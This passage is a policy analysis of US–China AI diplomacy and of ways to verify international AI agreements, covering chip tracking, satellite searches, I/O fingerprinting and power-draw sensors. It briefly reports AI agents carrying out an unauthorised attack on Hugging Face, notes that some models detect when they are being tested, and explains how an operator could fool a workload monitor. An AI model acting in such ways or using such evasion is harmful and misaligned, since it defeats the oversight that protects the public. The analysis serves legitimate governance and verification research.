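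Amodei moved towards legislation in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law requiring companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and would slow frontier development more generally. Amodei still calls a pause or halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

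Companies have found even modest cooperation hard. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. In September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign. The accord covers how companies supervise their models, not how fast they develop them. It is not legally enforceable, so it cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law.

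Amodei proposes talks with China alongside restrictions on its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft and distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Armstrong and colleagues' full-information case gives some support for the restrictions, because a bigger lead allows the leader to be more careful. But the leader's safety depends on the lead divided by enmity. If export controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5. Falcucci essentially complains that Amodei's essay increases enmity. He cites research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, though he concedes that the study did not cover political leaders.

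### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In the same week that Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN, he agreed to a dialogue with Xi Jinping about AI risks. These positions are compatible because the dialogue imposes no controls. After meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, Bessent announced the dialogue and said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The two presidents approved both at their Washington summit a few days later.

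Xi's position had been similarly mixed. In July he said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". He could agree to an emergency channel without accepting limits on how quickly Chinese companies catch up.

Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead even though Jensen Huang had recently resigned as head of the American chip company Nvidia in a scandal that drew scrutiny to alleged chip smuggling into China. Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

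| Text or announcement | What it commits the parties to | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators | How much slower development should be |
| US–China AI dialogue, September | Exchange views on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November | What the talks should produce |
| US–China incident channel, September | Set up a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers and what each side must report |
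| US–China military crisis communications, September | Sign a memorandum of understanding | The memorandum's contents |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies to use internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Who the auditor is, how it tests and what happens if a company fails |
| Understanding on military decisions, November | Keep humans involved | Which decisions, how much involvement and how to check |

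Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, used the White House's fact sheet to identify the gaps in the incident channel. The two governments' accounts broadly matched, although the American one used "super intelligence" throughout. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the planned military memorandum, which was mentioned in a one-page Chinese statement with few details. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies' accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

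The November understanding is potentially the most ambitious of these, since the 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. Taken literally, a human role in "any" military decision would rule out autonomous weapons. But Bessent also described the understanding as meaning that AI should not independently authorise "major" military operations, which is a much weaker rule. The narrower reading is more likely, at least for the United States, because American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that same week. The public knows of the understanding mainly through Bessent, and neither government has explained how it would work.

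In the game's terms, none of the arrangements between the two governments requires either side to pace. They cover emergencies, in which both sides do better by talking even while they race. The arrangements are good evidence that rivals will coordinate when they give up almost nothing by doing so. They do not show whether Washington and Beijing see the larger contest as an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, though Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a payoff of 5 for winning.

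### How much cooperation is feasible?

Incident notification is the easiest level to reach, and the two governments have started on it. The difficulty is deciding which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it crossed from one country into the other, but would probably fail Chan's, because it injured nobody and did little economic damage.

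Triolo also pointed out that both governments first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after its agents' main attack on Hugging Face had ended. A hotline would not have helped during those six days, because the American government had no warning to pass on.

Past hotlines between the United States and China have been unreliable in crises. During the dispute over a Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023, Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 1999 American officials could not reach Chinese ones after bombing China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In both cases the Chinese government was angry with the United States, and an AI hotline would matter most at such times. Regular calls between technical staff about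 minor incidents might make officials more likely to answer during a serious one.

The United States and China could go further by sharing testing methods. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Chinese researchers would have more to contribute than before, because their monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI. However, only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year. Access to American models is also a problem. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The two countries could still compare methods on models whose weights are already public.

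Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible topics for cooperation on feasibility and value. One group had taken part in official talks under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was active in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the veterans of official talks gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The veterans' scepticism probably deserves more weight on feasibility, since they have watched such talks fail, although their experience comes from a period when few officials feared AI itself. When Kimmel combined the scores for feasibility and value, chemical, biological and nuclear threats scored well, as did biosecurity controls and the risk from non-state actors.

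Common capability thresholds would be much harder, because they could require a company to stop or change what it was doing. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds, but they have no common benchmark. American companies would also probably reach a shared threshold first and have to hold back while Chinese companies caught up, which Trump would dislike. If the rules then kept everyone at that level, China might never overtake the United States, which Xi would dislike. A threshold for help with biological weapons could avoid much of this problem, since neither economy needs that ability to compete, but a limit on recursive self-improvement would affect the race directly.

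A halt has the least support. Chan considers even "some kind of arms control treaty" very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In a scenario called Plan A, the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel criticises this scenario because China may see such a deal as a covert attempt to contain it. All three could be wrong if a much worse accident changed what governments believed they stood to gain or lose. The Mythos model's hacking abilities helped revive official talks within weeks, after diplomats had achieved very little in two years.

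### What middle powers can do without the leaders

Middle powers do not have enough computing capacity to compete at the frontier, but they still want to influence the rules for a technology that affects their citizens, as The Korea Times' first article points out. It suggests that they pool resources. The EU, with about 5% of the world's computing capacity, could at least run serious tests of other countries' models, and a group of smaller states could share the cost of skilled evaluators. Their ministers would then have evidence that did not come from an American company or a Chinese ministry.

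Middle powers could also start reporting incidents to one another without waiting for the United States and China to define "incident". Australia already has a case to contribute. A shared system would let several governments see whether the same agents had visited all of them, and their working definition might later be useful to the United States and China. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, and middle powers could begin some of that work among themselves.

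Changing what the leaders do is harder. The call that Norway and Finland launched in September asks for action but sets no penalty for ignoring it. A group of large markets could set one by refusing models from any developer that ignored an agreed threshold. In the game, if this reduced the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3, restraint would become possible for a state that was confident enough that its rival would also hold back. The threat would worry a company that hoped to sell shares on the strength of its foreign revenue, but it would worry a government much less if it wanted AI for military power.

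Some middle powers have more direct leverage over hardware. A Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI processors use. Using these as a bargaining tool would get the attention of the American and Chinese governments. But South Korea relies on the United States for its defence and on China for much of its trade, so it would be taking a considerable risk if it tried to slow a race that those two countries lead.

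## Could an agreement be verified, and by whom?

A government that held back its own companies would want evidence that its rival was doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how verification could provide that evidence. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the necessary technology.

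### What leaves a trace?

An agreement might cover large training runs, capability thresholds, safety tests, companies' internal use of AI for research, and incident reports. Large training runs are the easiest to notice, because they occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. AI systems that do AI research need chips too, but a data centre running them may look the same from outside as one serving customers.

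Crossing a capability threshold leaves no physical trace. Two models trained on the same number of chips can differ greatly in what they can do, so somebody has to test the models themselves. Safety tests leave records, but a company could falsify them. An incident may leave nothing for an inspector to find unless a victim notices it, as Hugging Face did.

Baker and colleagues reduce verification to four questions. Did the developer do what it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Are the known data centres doing anything else? Are there undeclared data centres? Anyone cheating has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so even excellent inspections of known sites achieve little if a country can hide another site.

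### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and that chipmaking machines and memory also come from very few suppliers. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Secret factories are not yet a serious worry, since they would be too large and complex to hide.

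Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, and Epoch's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. A full register would show rivals where a country keeps its computing power, which could help them choose military targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

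Satellites can search for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. Researchers measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but none of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

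Electricity records also become less useful at the same sizes, and inspectors need the utility's help to see them. Heavy power use day and night could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Satellites and electricity records are available now and expose few secrets, but neither shows what a data centre is computing. A determined state could also build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out that such sites exist.

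Inspectors on the ground can count chips, look for hidden rooms and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Visits can also expose a site's equipment and security arrangements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections as a less intrusive option, invasive only while inspectors set them up. Even on site, an inspector who sees 10,000 chips running can't tell by looking whether they are training a forbidden model.

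### Checking the work without seeing the model

The most precise evidence could come from the chips. Some have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties feed encrypted data into an agreed program and receive only the result. A chip could use it to sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, without revealing either. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

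Few governments would trust a rival's chips to report on themselves. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such security features on its own chips and AMD's. Manufacturers often cannot repair these flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables instead. A device at the edge of the data centre would compute a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of everything that went in or out. The verifier would receive only these fingerprints, which do not reveal the data. Later, the verifier would pick some at random, and the operator would have to send the original data to a secure facility. Computers there would check that the data matched the fingerprints,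 rerun the computation and tell the verifier whether it complied with the agreement, without revealing the data.

If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there was. The design lets each side watch the other's equipment, so they need not agree on a processor that both trust. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, provided that inspectors had made sure there was no other way out, but it would not directly stop the run.

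Sensors could reveal secret training by measuring the electricity a chip uses. In two trials in 2026, researchers taught software to recognise training from such measurements and achieved accuracies of 97% and 98%, but detection fell below 50% when training was disguised in some ways the software had not seen before. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current while one Nvidia chip did permitted work, and had software flag anything that looked different.

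Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When permitted work was interspersed, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of forbidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier could probably ignore most of them, since a real training run would set off many monitors at once, but nobody has yet shown this at scale.

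The method also depends on the operator running only permitted work while the verifier makes the recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that time, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. Kimpson did not test an operator who studied the detector and adapted to it, as a government surely would. The trial suggests that sensors could work on chips that companies already own, but it used one chip and a very small model.

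### Testing models and talking to staff

Verifying capability thresholds and rules about safety tests requires access to the model. Government institutes and METR already test unreleased models with companies' consent, so the basic methods exist. Testing between rivals is harder. The developer would worry that its model might be stolen, and the testers would not want to share questions that reveal what they know about biological weapons. Confidential computing might eventually protect both the model and the questions. Even perfect tests would miss a model the developer had hidden. Some models can also already detect when they are being tested.

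Staff can reveal things that sensors and tests would miss, such as a faked result or a second data centre. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. A government that broke an agreement with a project of that size would have to keep many people quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between staff and inspectors. Such programmes need no new technology and could start sooner than most alternatives. They could also expose company secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit what staff may disclose.

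It is hard to know how well whistleblowing would work. A state could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and an engineer who reported a secret military project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk. Whistleblowers may be least able to help with recursive self-improvement, because fewer people will know about the research if AI systems do most of the work on their successors.

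Incident reports also depend on staff and victims, but agreed definitions would make omissions easier to prove. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), a paper presented at IASEAI's second conference, recommends learning from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has a standard way of classifying nuclear incidents. It also proposes a register where companies and governments would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. If a company had promised to warn others within a day, investigators could compare that promise with what the company did.

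### An example: a limit on training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

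The number of chips required is the total number of operations divided by the number one chip can do in the time available. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If each chip averaged 40% of that speed, or about 396 trillion operations a second, it would complete about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in three months (90 days, or 7.776 million seconds). A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore need about 325 H100s, or 130 newer chips that were two and a half times as fast.

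Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with stated limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table applies the same assumptions to that range, allowing one kilowatt per H100.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.3 megawatts | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 3 megawatts | Unlikely |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 33 megawatts | Probably, unless someone hid it |
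| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 325 megawatts | Almost certainly |

The strictest limit is the hardest to enforce from outside, because the chips for a forbidden run would fit in a few shipping containers. MIRI's draft would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. However, the draft also requires approval for runs above 10²² operations, which 16 chips could reach in 18 days. Inspectors would have little chance of noticing a run of that size in an ordinary office.

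At a monitored site, inspectors would first compare the chips with the register. They would then work out how much computing the chips could have done and compare it with the declared work. If a job took twice as long as it should, or used too much power, the chips might also have been running an undeclared one. The developer would save copies of its model during training, and a secure computer would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to check that the results roughly matched. Inspectors would also have to check whether several smaller runs, perhaps at different sites, were parts of one large run.

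Any fixed limit gradually stops working as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, developers could match today's 325-chip run with about 12 chips, which is below the draft's limit of 16. In a little over three years, a run as capable as one at today's loosest limit, 10²⁷, would need fewer than 10,000 chips, and satellites could no longer reliably find the site. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

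Governments could lower the limit every year, but it would eventually cover ordinary people's computers. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, and would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check compliance. That restriction would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, since an algorithm needs no building or power supply. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit can hold forever. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This aim is more achievable, but it won't satisfy people who think no defence against superintelligence is possible.

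### Who would carry out the checks?

Many proposals take the IAEA as their model, including the one that Norway and Finland launched, as A News reported. António Guterres had supported a similar idea by 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). That earlier draft treaty borrowed from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The IAEA tracks nuclear material, inspects sites, monitors them with cameras and satellite images, and takes environmental samples. An AI agency could do most of this with chip registers and data centre visits, but it would have nothing to sample because computation leaves no residue. The IAEA can't punish violations itself and reports them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Under the same arrangement, an AI agency could deal with a small country that broke the rules, but not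 with the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China control from the start. They would be the only initial members of an executive council that oversees a technical body, and each could veto that body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it began. This is more realistic than a UN agency, since neither country would sign a treaty that let others outvote it. But the council would also have to approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies partly on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this.

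Other countries might object to a treaty that two states control. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead recommends a system centred on the UN, with fair representation for countries at different levels of development. Such a system would have more legitimacy, but more governments would want access to sensitive information about the leading laboratories.

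The United States and China could also check each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did under their nuclear arms treaties. This seems the most feasible first step, because they would not have to create an agency or share secrets with anyone else. Other countries would have to trust the two rivals to report each other's violations. Baker and colleagues think other countries might do so, since each rival would have a strong interest in catching the other.

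### Objections

Companies and governments fear that inspectors would steal secrets. Fingerprints and secure testing facilities are the best answer, but they are not ready. Until they are, MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. The nuclear treaties managed a similar risk by having the host country's staff accompany inspectors everywhere. An escort can stop an inspector from removing a storage device, but may not stop an expert from learning how a rival arranges its equipment.

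Verification could also help governments control their own people. MIRI's plan would concentrate computing power in monitored facilities and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power. This reply will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon. Limiting checks to sites with thousands of chips, as Baker and colleagues do, would leave most people unmonitored, but it would miss training runs near MIRI's limit.

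Finally, detection may come too late. A country with 325,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in three months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that destroying existing chips might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they decided against it because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use. Other governments would therefore have to agree in advance how to respond within those three months. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from also abandoning the limits to imposing sanctions and even attacking, but do not say which of these a nuclear power would take seriously.

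### What independent organisations can do

Independent organisations have already done much of the design work. MIRI wrote a treaty, Koopmanschap and Barten work for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, and a designer of the fingerprinting device works at SaferAI. Such groups can also run trials without waiting for a treaty. They could test Kimpson's sensors on hundreds of chips, or pay security experts to try to defeat the fingerprinting device. Governments that later created an inspectorate could recruit people who had done this work.

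Only states can give inspectors a right of entry, make chip manufacturers report their sales, protect whistleblowers from prosecution, or impose penalties. They could try some of these powers before any agreement exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using American export controls as a test, since officials already need to know where exported chips go and who uses them. But China might not trust methods the United States developed to enforce those controls, which is a good reason for the two countries to develop some together.

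*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which technical work rivals can share safely. Yoshua Bengio and researchers from the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, are among its authors. The paper considers whether cooperation would make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

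Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and common protocols to be easier to share than infrastructure or model testing. Verification often only confirms a claim a developer has already made, such as how much computation it used, so it need not teach a rival how to build a better model. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software, could help either side build stronger models, and tests for dangerous abilities may require knowledge about weapons that no government wants to give away.

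Verification research carries some risk too. Work on chip security could reveal flaws in a country's hardware, and a partner could secretly weaken a device so it later misses violations. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. The two sides could also agree in advance on what a sensor may record, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did for the cameras on their observation flights.

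The Cold War offers an encouraging example. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disputed for years whether they could measure explosions accurately enough to enforce the limit. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force two years later. American and Chinese researchers could begin more modestly by testing sensors together on older chips and publicly available models, which would reveal very little.
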